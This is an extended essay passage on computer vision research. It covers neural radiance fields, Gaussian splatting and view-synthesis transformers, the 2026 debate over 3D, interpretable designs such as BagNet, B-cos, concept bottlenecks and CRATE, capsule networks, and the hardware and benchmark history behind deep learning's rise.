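While reconstruction was becoming less explicit, the models used for drawing scenes from new viewpoints became more so. From 2020, the leading method was the neural radiance field, or NeRF. It stores a scene as a small network that takes a 3D position and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To draw one pixel, a program queries the network at many points along the line of sight and blends the answers:

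C = Σ cᵢ αᵢ Π (1 − αⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the colour at point i, αᵢ is its opacity, and the product runs over all the points in front of it. If a red haze with opacity 0.6 is in front of a solid blue wall, the pixel is 60% red and 40% blue.

3D Gaussian splatting, which Bernhard Kerbl and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the blending formula but drops the network. It stores the scene as a long list of soft coloured blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. On a standard set of scenes, it trained in about 40 minutes and drew 134 pictures per second, while the most accurate NeRF took 48 hours to train and many seconds to draw each picture. Splatting's pictures scored slightly lower (27.2 decibels, compared with 27.7 for the NeRF), and its files were about 85 times larger. Splatting has since displaced NeRFs in most uses.

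Splatting's success is a counterexample to the idea that explicit representations always give way to networks. But it won mainly because it was fast, and its readability is limited. Someone can delete or move a blob, which is very hard to do with the weights of a NeRF. However, a typical scene has millions of blobs, none of them labelled as part of a chair or a wall, and the training only requires that they look right together from the photographed viewpoints. Splatting also normally needs a starting set of 3D points, usually from COLMAP, while a NeRF needs only the photos and their camera poses.

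### Drawing new views without a 3D model

Some networks skip the 3D model. LVSM, which Haian Jin and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a transformer that takes a few photographs with their camera positions, plus the position of a new camera, and outputs the view from that camera. It has no points, depths or blending formula. It beat the best earlier networks, including one that predicted Gaussian splats, by 1.5 to 3.5 decibels.

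*The Less You Depend, The More You Learn* (2025) removed the camera positions as well. Across three datasets, methods that relied less on 3D knowledge gained more from extra training data. The largest training set had 66,000 scenes, and the paper leaves open whether the trend continues beyond that. This looks like good evidence for the bitter lesson, at least up to that scale.

A later paper, *Scaling View Synthesis Transformers* (2026), describes SVSM, a more efficient network that beat LVSM on videos of house interiors. With more than two input photographs, however, SVSM stopped improving with added computation much earlier than LVSM did. Adding PRoPE, a formula that builds the geometric relation between the cameras into the attention mechanism, allowed SVSM to keep improving and give better results than LVSM for the same computation. So dropping the explicit 3D model helped, but this design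 still benefited from being given the known relation between the cameras. Other gains have had little to do with geometry. *Efficient-LVSM* (2026) improved both quality and speed by processing the input photographs and the new view in separate streams.

Video generators go further, since most receive no camera positions and have no explicit model of space. Google's Genie models, for example, generate worlds frame by frame as a user walks through them. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, interviewed Vincent Sitzmann of MIT, whose group developed a training method behind some of these systems. Sitzmann calls them a first glimpse of a universal simulator, but also describes a "goldfish problem." In a generated version of Minecraft, a player could look at a mountain, turn away, and turn back to find it had changed shape or vanished. Google DeepMind reported in August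 2025 that Genie 3's memory of what it had shown lasted about a minute. A splatted scene doesn't have this problem, because the mountain stays in the list of blobs when it is out of view.

### The 2026 dispute over 3D

Sitzmann started the dispute with a blog post, *The flavor of the bitter lesson for computer vision*, which predicts that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away." In his view, 3D reconstruction, point tracking and segmentation are conventional steps between seeing and acting, and researchers still train a separate model for each. World models skip these steps and solve a far more general problem. He expects that a single system that learns both to perceive and to act will absorb these separate tasks.

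Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) replies that 3D is a measurable property of the world, unlike a grammar that linguists devised. A shape is the same whether people choose to record it as points, blobs or a mesh. On this view, reconstruction is a kind of measurement, like a CT scan, and systems can learn from its results as raw data. The paper also points out that engineers, film-makers and scientists use computer vision for purposes that don't involve robots.

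The distinction between a property and its representation explains some of the results above. Adding the relation between cameras, which is a fact like projection, helped SVSM scale, while LVSM did better without point clouds and splats, which are chosen representations. But "measurement" doesn't fit some of what reconstruction programs do. A CT scanner takes enough X-ray readings to determine the answer almost completely, whereas a few photographs often leave gaps that a learned prior fills in. The Brown reply even suggests that programs which generate the unseen back of an object could count as learned measurement, although nobody has measured the back.

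Its second argument is about the amount of training data. Image generators train on billions of pictures, and one robot world model trained on 44,000 hours of video. By contrast, a well-known generator of 3D objects used fewer than a million examples, and DUSt3R and VGGT used 8 to 20 million pairs of images and 3D points. The reply concedes that this is only an observation and needs further quantification. The counts are hard to compare because the systems do different jobs and one 3D model of a chair contains far more information than one photograph of it.

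VGGT-Ω provides some evidence against the claim. Its accuracy was still rising at two million scenes. It also started from DINOv3, which Meta had trained on about 1.7 billion ordinary pictures. Without DINOv3, it needed four to eight times as many training steps to reach similar accuracy. Some of the apparent data efficiency of 3D training therefore comes from earlier training on 2D images, which is partly acknowledged in a footnote in the Brown reply.

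Others in the debate focus more on the supply of data than on efficiency. *Why I Don't Work on 3D Anymore*, by a researcher who moved to video, argues that people upload millions of hours of video at no cost to the companies that train on it, and that 3D has no comparable source. That is a reason to expect money and talent to leave 3D, whether or not it is the better representation. Han (2026), in *From 3D Vision to Multimodal Intelligence*, argues that 3D should become one ability of larger models that also handle text and images, and Wang and colleagues expect something similar in the long run. *3D & The Bitter Lesson* defends separate perception modules for robots on the grounds that recordings of robot actions are too scarce for a system to learn to see from them alone.

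The field's institutions have not picked a side. At CVPR's *Workshop on "Bitter Lessons"* (2026), on 3 June at the main computer vision conference, one talk had the same title as Sitzmann's post and another was called "Mid-level vision is dead; long live mid-level vision!" That week CVPR (2026) gave its best-paper award to D4RT, a feed-forward transformer that reconstructs moving scenes from video. The best student paper introduced O-Voxel, a new explicit format for 3D objects. Both systems output 3D geometry that people can inspect, though people can't inspect the steps D4RT takes to produce it. A year earlier, in *Radiance Fields and the Future of Generative Media*, Barron, one of the inventors of NeRF, had told an audience at Stanford that video generators should make researchers reconsider the role of 3D.

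A robot experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing whether 3D is useful to systems that act. They gave OpenVLA-OFT, a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, additional input from VGGT-Ω. Its average success rate on simulated tasks rose from 97.1% to 98.5%, so it failed about half as often. Training on geometry therefore helped a system that acts, which is evidence against dismissing 3D as unnecessary. But the additional input was a set of internal vectors that VGGT-Ω uses to pass information between photographs, and nobody had assigned meanings to them. A person who checked VGGT-Ω's depth maps or camera positions for errors would have been inspecting outputs that the robot never used.

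## Have vision models built to be interpretable kept up with ordinary ones?

Engineers kept scanner physics and camera geometry because these improved results, with any gain in interpretability a side benefit. Other researchers have built vision models mainly so that people can understand them. On ImageNet, the most accurate of these models come within a percentage point of ordinary networks of similar size. However, they tend to be less interpretable than designs that give up more accuracy. Most of the ordinary networks in these comparisons are also much less accurate than the current best.

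### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, though many researchers assume they must be. In 2016 DARPA, the American defence research agency, illustrated this assumption with a chart of accuracy against explainability. Rudin points out that the chart's axes had no units and that it was not based on an experiment.

Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables of records. Besides the three re-arrest rules, Rudin describes a project that used repair tickets and cable records to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them significantly improved the predictions. In a 2018 contest on credit risk, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then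 explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable model, which performed just as well and won a prize.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. When data are limited, many models score almost equally well, and if that set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable one. The argument gives less reason for confidence about photographs, because nobody has found a short rule for recognising a sparrow from pixels.

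Rudin's example from vision is the prototype network, which compares parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, such as the throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But they measure similarity between lists of internal features, and Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, object that two patches can have similar features without sharing anything a person would recognise.

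### BagNet

Brendel and Bethge's own design revives an older method. Before 2012, many recognition programs counted how often certain small patterns occurred in a picture and ignored where they were. BagNet does something similar with learned features. It is a ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters in place of most of the 3 × 3 ones, so that each feature depends only on a small patch. The network works in three steps:

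1. It turns every patch, for example of 33 × 33 pixels, into 2,048 numbers.
2. A linear classifier turns those numbers into evidence for or against each category.
3. The network averages the evidence over all the patches.

A person can therefore see exactly how much each patch contributed. If four patches give 8, 2, 1 and −3 for "flamingo", the score is their average, 2. Without the first patch, it would be 0.

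Brendel and Bethge used this to see what BagNet relied on. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. As with the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, testing accuracy on similar photographs would not have exposed the problem.

BagNet's five best guesses included the correct category for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. The lower figure is about the level of a single AlexNet. The older pattern-counting programs had reached at most 75%, and an ordinary ResNet-50, the network BagNet is based on, reaches about 93%. With the larger patches, BagNet makes roughly 1.7 times as many errors as ResNet-50 and processes pictures at about a quarter of the speed.

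BagNet loses accuracy because it wrongly assumes that how an object's parts fit together doesn't matter. Five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would. It is also transparent only in how it adds up the evidence from different patches of an image, and nobody can read the calculation that turns a patch of fingers into evidence for a fish.

### B-cos networks

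B-cos networks trace each decision back to individual pixels without restricting the network to small patches. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the results, which gives ‖w‖‖x‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists of numbers. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, fix the length of w at one and multiply by a further power of the cosine:

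output = ‖x‖ cos θ · |cos θ|^(B−1)

If B is 2, an input with a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.81‖x‖, and one with a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.09‖x‖. The first response is nine times the second, compared with three times in an ordinary unit. Since a unit responds strongly only to inputs that closely match its weights, training tends to make the weights resemble the patterns the unit detects.

The design also removes the constants that ordinary units add to their outputs. For any one picture, each layer then amounts to multiplication by a matrix, and these matrices combine into a single one that turns pixels into category scores. Each score is the sum of the pixels' contributions, except that in vision transformers position labels contribute too. The combined matrix is different for each picture, so it explains only one decision at a time.

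To test these summaries, Böhle and colleagues made collages of nine photographs from different categories and measured how much of the evidence for a category fell on the photograph from that category. A B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90%, compared with about 27% for a popular post-hoc method applied to an ordinary ResNet-50.

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, found a cheaper way to make such networks. They took ordinary trained networks, converted them to the B-cos form and continued training. The table combines both teams' results for accuracy on ImageNet:

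| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti, the smallest transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-L, the largest transformer | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, stronger training | 80.9% | 79.5% | 77.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, stronger training | 82.5% | 77.5% | – |

The accuracy gap between B-cos and ordinary transformers trained from scratch shrinks from ten points to less than one as the models get larger, which is encouraging. But the gap grows with better training. B-cos lost 0.2 points on the standard ResNet-50, 1.4 on the improved one and 5.0 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Böhle and colleagues expect B-cos to improve with more tuning, since other researchers had carefully tuned the stronger training method for ordinary ConvNeXt networks. They may be right, but so far B-cos has matched ordinary networks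 mainly where those networks were not very good. An ordinary ViT-L trained on more data reaches about 85%.

Conversion has a similar limit. The converted networks beat the originals for five of the 12 designs, although the converted ones had also received extra training. But the best original, the improved ResNet-50, lost 3.6 points when converted.

A map of pixels does not show what the network recognised in them. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing sparse autoencoders between B-cos layers, so that each score splits into contributions from dictionary entries. In one picture of a school bus, an entry for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score. FaCT calculates its answer from the dictionary entries alone, so they account for the whole score, whereas the autoencoder for GPT-4 only approximated a separate model's activations. Participants in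 a user study found the concepts easier to interpret than those from earlier methods, and the paper describes the network's ImageNet accuracy as competitive. People still have to look at examples of each entry to decide what to call it.

### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models start with concepts that people have already named. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who made the approach well known in 2020, trained one network to predict 112 labelled attributes of birds and a second to predict which of 200 species a bird belongs to from those attributes. If the first network wrongly predicts a black wing, a birdwatcher can correct that attribute and see how the predicted species changes.

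An ordinary network identified 82.5% of the birds correctly. A bottleneck model reached 80.1% when its two parts were trained together and 76.0% when they were trained separately. At grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, perhaps because radiologists' concepts cover most of what the grade depends on.

Labelling attributes is expensive, so later versions get the labels from other models. In 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list visual features of each category and used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to determine which features each picture showed. This made it feasible to train a concept bottleneck on ImageNet without human concept labels. Their model reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50 it was built on. Developers have since put concept bottlenecks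 into language models too.

### When the label stays and the meaning drifts

These accuracy figures may make the bottlenecks look better than they are, because a concept can carry information beyond what its name describes, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose two equally common species both have red wings. The true answer to "red wings?" is yes for both, so it can't distinguish them. But during training, the first network may learn to output 0.9 for one species and 0.7 for the other. The second network can then tell them apart with a threshold of 0.8, while a person reading the concept sees "yes" for red wings both times.

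*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this case task leakage and defines it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true value of the concept, Ĉ is the network's estimate, Y is the category, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the example, the true value reveals nothing about the species and the estimate reveals it completely. Concepts can also leak information about one another.

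Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards predicting the correct species, however the information reaches the second network. Leakage may explain part of the four-point advantage of Koh and colleagues' joint model over the separate one, whose second network was trained on the true attributes and so could not learn to use hidden signals.

A simple 2021 experiment by Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed the effect. They gave a bottleneck model only two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, then used it to tell odd digits from even ones in pictures that contained neither. The concepts should have been useless, but the model did better than chance. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows the same effect in a more realistic model. Early in training, the model's values for the concept "athletic performance" formed separate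 groups according to the category it was about to predict.

Long lists of concepts make the problem worse. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a network describes each picture with d numbers and the categories are separable, a list of random "concepts" whose length is proportional to d will very probably keep them separable. This is because enough different weighted sums of a set of numbers usually let you recover the numbers, as three sums usually do for three unknowns. A language model can easily suggest thousands of concepts, and many networks use fewer numbers than that to describe a picture. High accuracy from such a bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that the concepts' names mean anything.

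Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- *Concept Flow Models* arranges the decisions in a tree and gives each branch only a few concepts. With m branching points, random concepts would have to be about m times as numerous to preserve the categories.
- *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a penalty for leakage during training. The groups for "athletic performance" nearly merged, and measured task leakage fell from 0.208 to 0.145, which still leaves most of it.
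- *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises information about the picture that isn't needed for the category. It reports less leakage and higher accuracy for six kinds of bottleneck, and says the method closes much of the gap to ordinary networks.

Low leakage doesn't guarantee a readable model either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one run of each. The original bottleneck scored 0.052 for task leakage and a probabilistic version 0.108. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, because it predicts the category from the image and not from its concepts.

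These repairs may remove information the model needs, because human lists of concepts are usually incomplete and leakage may supply what they omit. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that forcing some designs to predict from the bottleneck alone can make them substantially worse. But if the leakage remains, a user who corrects "red wings" would also change the hidden signal about species, with unpredictable results. Checking whether the concept predictions are correct won't reveal this problem, since 0.9 and 0.7 both count as the right answer. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has made a related argument about labels in world models.

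### CRATE

CRATE, short for Coding RATE Transformer, has no named concepts. Its designers wrote down a mathematical goal and derived each layer as a step towards it. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) introduced the design, which looks for a representation Z of the image patches that maximises

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

R(Z) estimates how many bits are needed to describe all the patches together, and a high value means they are distinct. Rᶜ(Z) estimates how many bits are needed to describe the patches using a few learned groups of directions, and a low value means they fit these groups well. ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero numbers in Z.

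Each layer has two steps. The first is meant to lower Rᶜ and closely resembles attention, except that it uses one matrix where attention uses three. The second is an iteration of ISTA, the sparse coding algorithm that Gregor and LeCun unrolled.

The original CRATE scaled poorly. Trained only on ImageNet, the Base model reached 70.8%, and the Large model, with more than three times as many weights, reached 71.3%. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, suspected the sparse coding step, which had far fewer weights than the matching part of an ordinary transformer. They made three changes and called the result CRATE-α:

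1. They made the dictionary of patterns four times as large, which added 5.3 points.
2. They used a second, separate dictionary to turn the coefficients back into features, which added 2.0 points.
3. They added the result to the step's input instead of replacing the input, which added 0.7 points.

Together, these changes raised the accuracy of a Base model with 32-pixel patches from 68.5% to 76.5%. Yang and colleagues trained first on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 14 million pictures, and then on the standard ImageNet set. With 8-pixel patches, the Base model reached 83.2% and the Large model reached 85.1%. The best earlier CRATE-B had reached 79.5%.

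Small patches are expensive, however. The 85.1% model took about 39,000 core-hours to train, four times as many as the version with 14-pixel patches, which scored 83.9%. The vision transformers that Yang and colleagues used for comparison had 16-pixel patches and the same pretraining collection:

| Size, with 16-pixel patches | CRATE-α | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 81.2% | 84.0% |
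| Large | 84.6% | 85.2% |

The Large models are well matched, although CRATE-α used about 10% more arithmetic per picture and had about 17% fewer weights. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gap is closing as the models grow, but the Base comparison is less fair because the transformer had worked with higher-resolution pictures. They also trained a Huge model on more than a billion captioned images. It reached 72.3% on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels, 2.5 points more than the Large model. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored higher, though its training setup was somewhat different. CRATE-α improves with scale, but there is no clear evidence that it catches up with ordinary transformers.

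### Did scaling weaken the derivation?

Yang and colleagues write that their changes preserve CRATE's mathematical interpretability. That claim is reasonable for the first change, a larger dictionary, which is common in sparse coding. It is harder to defend for the second, which uses a different dictionary to produce the output. Sparse coding chooses coefficients so that the original dictionary reproduces the input, and once a different dictionary is used, the original problem no longer determines what the output should be. After the third change, the step expands the features fourfold, sets negative values to zero, shrinks the features back and adds them to its input. The standard block in an ordinary transformer does nearly the same, so as CRATE became more accurate, it also became more like the design it was supposed to explain.

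The attention step had a problem from the start. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* acknowledges that its derivation uses approximations whose validity "may be explored", and Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, explored them. Rᶜ is a sum of terms like log s, where s measures how spread out the patches are in one direction. Near s = 1,

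log s ≈ (s − 1) − (s − 1)²/2

The derivation drops the first term. The part that remains gets smaller as s grows, so a step that lowers this part increases the spread the step was meant to reduce. When Hu and colleagues stacked 12 attention steps with random weights, Rᶜ rose at every layer.

Hu and colleagues then trained several versions of CRATE on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. The version that followed the published derivation most closely scored 43.4%. Reversing the sign, so that the step actually compressed, raised this to 55.1%. The version researchers use scored 62.4%, but it replaces one of the derived matrices with a freely learned one, which Hu and colleagues say "sacrifices the mathematical interpretability".

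The complete network behaves better than its attention step alone. Hu and colleagues found that before training, the overall objective improved through roughly the first nine of 12 layers, possibly because the sparse coding step compensated for the attention step. After training, the objective worsened at almost every layer. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a more favourable account, in which every layer lowers both the compression and sparsity measures. Hu and colleagues used only small networks and small images, so scale may partly explain the disagreement.

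Researchers are still revising the derivation. One successor reduces the computation that attention needs for large numbers of patches, and *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) uses a different optimisation algorithm to derive a network made only of attention modules.

Even an exact derivation would explain only the purpose of each step. Lipton's decomposability also requires every weight to have an intuitive meaning, and nobody has assigned meanings to the roughly 250 million weights of the Large CRATE-α. As evidence that the network is readable in practice, Yang and colleagues show that its internal features outline objects without being trained to. On a standard test of such outlines, scored from 0 to 100, the Base model scored 1.1 and the Large model 1.4, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary Base transformer and above 50 for systems trained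 for the task. An outline also shows only where an object is. Finding a mistake like BagNet's reliance on fingers would require studying a trained CRATE with post-hoc methods, much as with an ordinary network.

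## How much of the outcome was due to hardware, data and the habits of the field?

Böhle and colleagues said B-cos networks were less accurate partly because researchers had put far more work into tuning the training of ordinary networks. Defenders of almost any losing method could say something similar. HOG and total variation may have lost because their assumptions were false, or because graphics chips, a huge set of labelled photographs and a change of fashion happened to favour their rivals. If the second explanation is right, the history is much weaker evidence about the structured methods people propose today.

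### Twenty years of CVPR abstracts

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure how closely vision research has followed Sutton's advice to rely on general methods and computation. They took about 200 random papers a year from CVPR, from 2005 to 2024, and had three language models rate each title and abstract. The models gave scores from 0 to 10 for how far a paper favoured:

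- learning from data over human engineering
- search and optimisation over hand-made rules
- methods that improve with more computation
- general methods over specialised ones
- fundamental principles over imitation of the brain

Scores for learning and for scaling with computation rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for search did not rise, although Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the three models scored between 0.57 and 0.69 on the first four dimensions but only 0.18 on the last.

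Yousefi and Collins added up the five scores and compared each paper's total with its citations. Before 2015, the total explained 5% or less of the variation in citations among papers from the same year. It explained 17% in 2015 and 13% in each of the next two years. In 2017, one extra point out of 50 was associated with about 20% more citations. The relationship then weakened, disappeared in 2021 and later partly recovered. A temporary advantage for high-scoring papers while the field was switching methods fits these numbers better than Yousefi and Collins's view that Sutton's principles became increasingly important to a paper's influence.

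A more basic problem with the ratings is that the instructions partly determine the result. They list deep learning and neural networks as examples of learning, and hand-crafted features as an example of engineering, so scores were almost bound to rise after 2012. They also list sparsity and smoothness as fundamental principles, so a paper on total variation or sparse coding could earn points for agreeing with Sutton, even though he would count those assumptions as built-in knowledge. An unrolled MRI network would probably score well for learning, and its abstract might not mention that the scanner's physics was still built into the network.

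No human experts checked the scores, and the language models were trained on text written after deep learning became dominant, so they may have recognised famous papers. Citations measure attention, which depends on fashion as well as merit. The study is decent evidence that vision researchers changed what they wrote about, but it can't show why.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that lost for a long time. Researchers had deep convolutional networks by 1982 and by 1989 were training them with backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each weight affects the error, but the networks were not widely accepted until about two decades later.

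Most of a network's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Thousands of these multiplications can run at once, but an ordinary processor handles only a few at a time and fetches data from memory relatively slowly. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, do many simple calculations in parallel. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

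The available chips influenced AlexNet's design. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* explains that the network was too big for one graphics chip (GPU) with 3 gigabytes of memory. AlexNet's inventors therefore split it in half across two chips and let the halves communicate only in certain layers. Training took five to six days, and they expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

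Earlier hardware and software had favoured explicit structure. Hooker points out that LISP and Prolog, the main AI programming languages until the mid-1990s, were well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Several specialised computers of the 1980s were built for these languages. She argues that it is hard to separate the popularity of rule-based AI from the influence of these tools.

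Much of this history is compatible with Sutton's argument, since neural networks won when computation became cheap enough. Hooker adds that the type of computation matters as well as the amount. In *The Better Lesson?*, Rieck imagines a reviewer in the 1980s who could have predicted that processors would get faster, but not that games would lead to chips so well suited to neural networks. The early convolutional networks did not scale by the standards many reviewers now apply.

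Graphics chips can also favour explicit structure. Gaussian splatting displaced NeRFs largely because these chips can sort and blend millions of blobs much faster than they can run a neural network at many points along every line of sight.

However, hardware does not explain well why classical methods were less accurate. Better chips made it practical to train DnCNN, but BM3D's assumptions were false regardless of the hardware. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks are one of the few cases where researchers have examined this question closely.

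### Capsule networks

Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the capsule network, or CapsNet, in 2017. It was meant to represent objects as arrangements of parts, as deformable part models had, but to learn the parts itself. A capsule is a small group of units that outputs a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length represents how likely it is that a part is present, and its direction represents properties such as the part's position, size and angle.

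Each capsule i casts a vote uᵢⱼ for what every larger object j would look like if the part belonged to it. The network combines the votes into an estimate vⱼ of each object, then repeats two steps:

bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + uᵢⱼ · vⱼ
cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)

Here bᵢⱼ records how well the part's vote agrees with the object, and cᵢⱼ is the share of the part's output that goes to that object. A capsule for a wheel might start by sending half its output to "car" and half to "house". If its vote scores 2 for agreement with the car and 0 for agreement with the house, the car's share rises to 88%. The final shares should form a parse tree, which a person could read as a diagram of which parts belong to which objects.

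The original capsule network did very well on handwritten digits, but nobody has shown it working on ImageNet. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) could find no capsule design that scored above 60.07% on ImageNet, at a time when the best networks of other kinds exceeded 90%.

Capsules struggled partly because they ran slowly. In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) describe their own difficulties with them. Software for graphics chips relies on a small set of routines that experts have optimised by hand, and capsules need operations outside that set. The best workaround was to rearrange the data to fit existing routines, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than necessary. Tools that write new routines automatically were unreliable. In a test on ordinary convolution, an hour's search produced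 code about eight times slower than it should have been. They conclude that engineers are doing excellent work on five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore.

This obstacle was real, but it could be reduced. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) used custom routines to make training 2.2 times faster.

Mitterreiter and colleagues tested 121 capsule network designs of various sizes on distorted digits and small photographs, and found no sign of a parse tree. In the middle layers, a capsule sent its output to nearly the same places whatever the picture showed. In one set of networks with 16 capsules in each middle layer, only about six were still active by the fourth layer, because the training signal had become too weak to reach the others. These networks still identified 99.2% of the distorted digits correctly.

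Faster chips would not have made those networks represent parts and wholes. Faster experiments might have helped someone find a repair, so hardware could still be partly responsible for the failure. But anyone who relied on the diagram to understand the trained network would have been misled, because the network could score well without building a tree of parts and wholes. Concept bottlenecks have the same weakness when a unit labelled with a concept carries other information.

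### ImageNet and the return of neural networks

Before ImageNet, most labelled image collections contained tens of thousands of pictures. In the invented error curves for structured and learned methods, the structured method was ahead in that range. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that "people did not believe in data" at the time. Hand-designed methods had an advantage because datasets were small, but that advantage seemed to hold for vision in general.

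ImageNet removed that advantage, but its contests ranked programs only by their errors and gave no credit for being readable or for learning from few examples. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes Koch and Peterson's argument that such tests suit deep learning because scaling it up reliably improves the score. They partly blame this for the rapid decline of several other approaches around 2014, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines. If researchers can publish only by setting a record, extending a proven method is safer than developing a new one. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA's promotion of shared tests had already helped machine learning displace rule-based AI.

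This criticism doesn't explain the gap in accuracy. *Position* (2026), a paper on what machine learning research should reward, notes that small leads on a benchmark can depend on the test set or random variation. But AlexNet led by about ten percentage points, and features learned on ImageNet then gave the best results on PASCAL VOC, where part models had been strong.

Social obstacles had also delayed neural networks. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) trace a long conflict between "symbolic" researchers, who wrote rules and logic, and "connectionist" researchers, who trained networks. They compared citations over time to some 65,000 symbolic publications and 106,000 connectionist ones. They also mapped the 100 authors most cited in papers on artificial intelligence, and found two distinct camps. In their account, the symbolic camp mocked and excluded the connectionists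 for decades. The connectionists returned by using massive data and computing power to pursue the goals of symbolic AI with learning machines, an idea from mid-twentieth-century cybernetics.

A similar exclusion happened in computer vision. The AlexNet team recalls that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson suggests that without ImageNet, acceptance might have taken many more years. Deep learning's success then led to a dedicated conference. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes how LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR in 2013.

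Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group built some of the earlier networks, disputes the account that the field shut out neural networks. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* points out that a convolutional network running on graphics chips won a traffic-sign contest in 2011, making a third as many errors as its closest artificial competitor. Both accounts can be true, since a method can win specialised contests while the main conferences remain sceptical.

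The exclusion makes the 2012 results stronger evidence for learned methods, because neural networks won on a test their critics accepted, when the field's habits favoured hand-designed features. Since about 2014, those habits have favoured learned methods instead. Rieck complains that reviewers now reject promising mathematical ideas because they seem unlikely to scale. The shortage of competitive structured methods in recent years is therefore weaker evidence against structure than the defeats of 2012.

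### Where the human knowledge went

Brooks's reply to Sutton, *A Better Lesson*, appeared about a week after Sutton's essay and goes well beyond convolution. Brooks argues that deep learning still relies on human ingenuity, which has moved to designing the network, choosing how to train it, and deciding what the labels should say. He calls it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out of the comparison. He wants to compare everything each solution requires, including electricity, and notes that a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts while a human brain uses 20.

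He wrongly predicted that a network without convolution would need many orders of magnitude more computation, because it would have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. The following year, vision transformers learned this with less computation than comparable convolutional networks. His general point about the resources required holds up better, because very few organisations had enough labelled photographs to train vision transformers.

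Rogers supports her point about human knowledge in training text by pointing out that chess programs can easily generate unlimited games, while good text has to come from people. Developers also select training data to improve scores on particular benchmarks. Rogers compares this to writing hundreds of rules by hand, as developers used to do, except that they now supply hundreds of examples of each pattern and don't know which patterns they have covered. She thinks this dependence on people is unavoidable when the model is supposed to learn human knowledge.

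Vision models also depend on people, though less obviously. DINOv3 learned from photographs without human labels, but people had chosen what to photograph. Such choices affect what a network learns, as when BagNet relied on anglers' fingers to identify fish.

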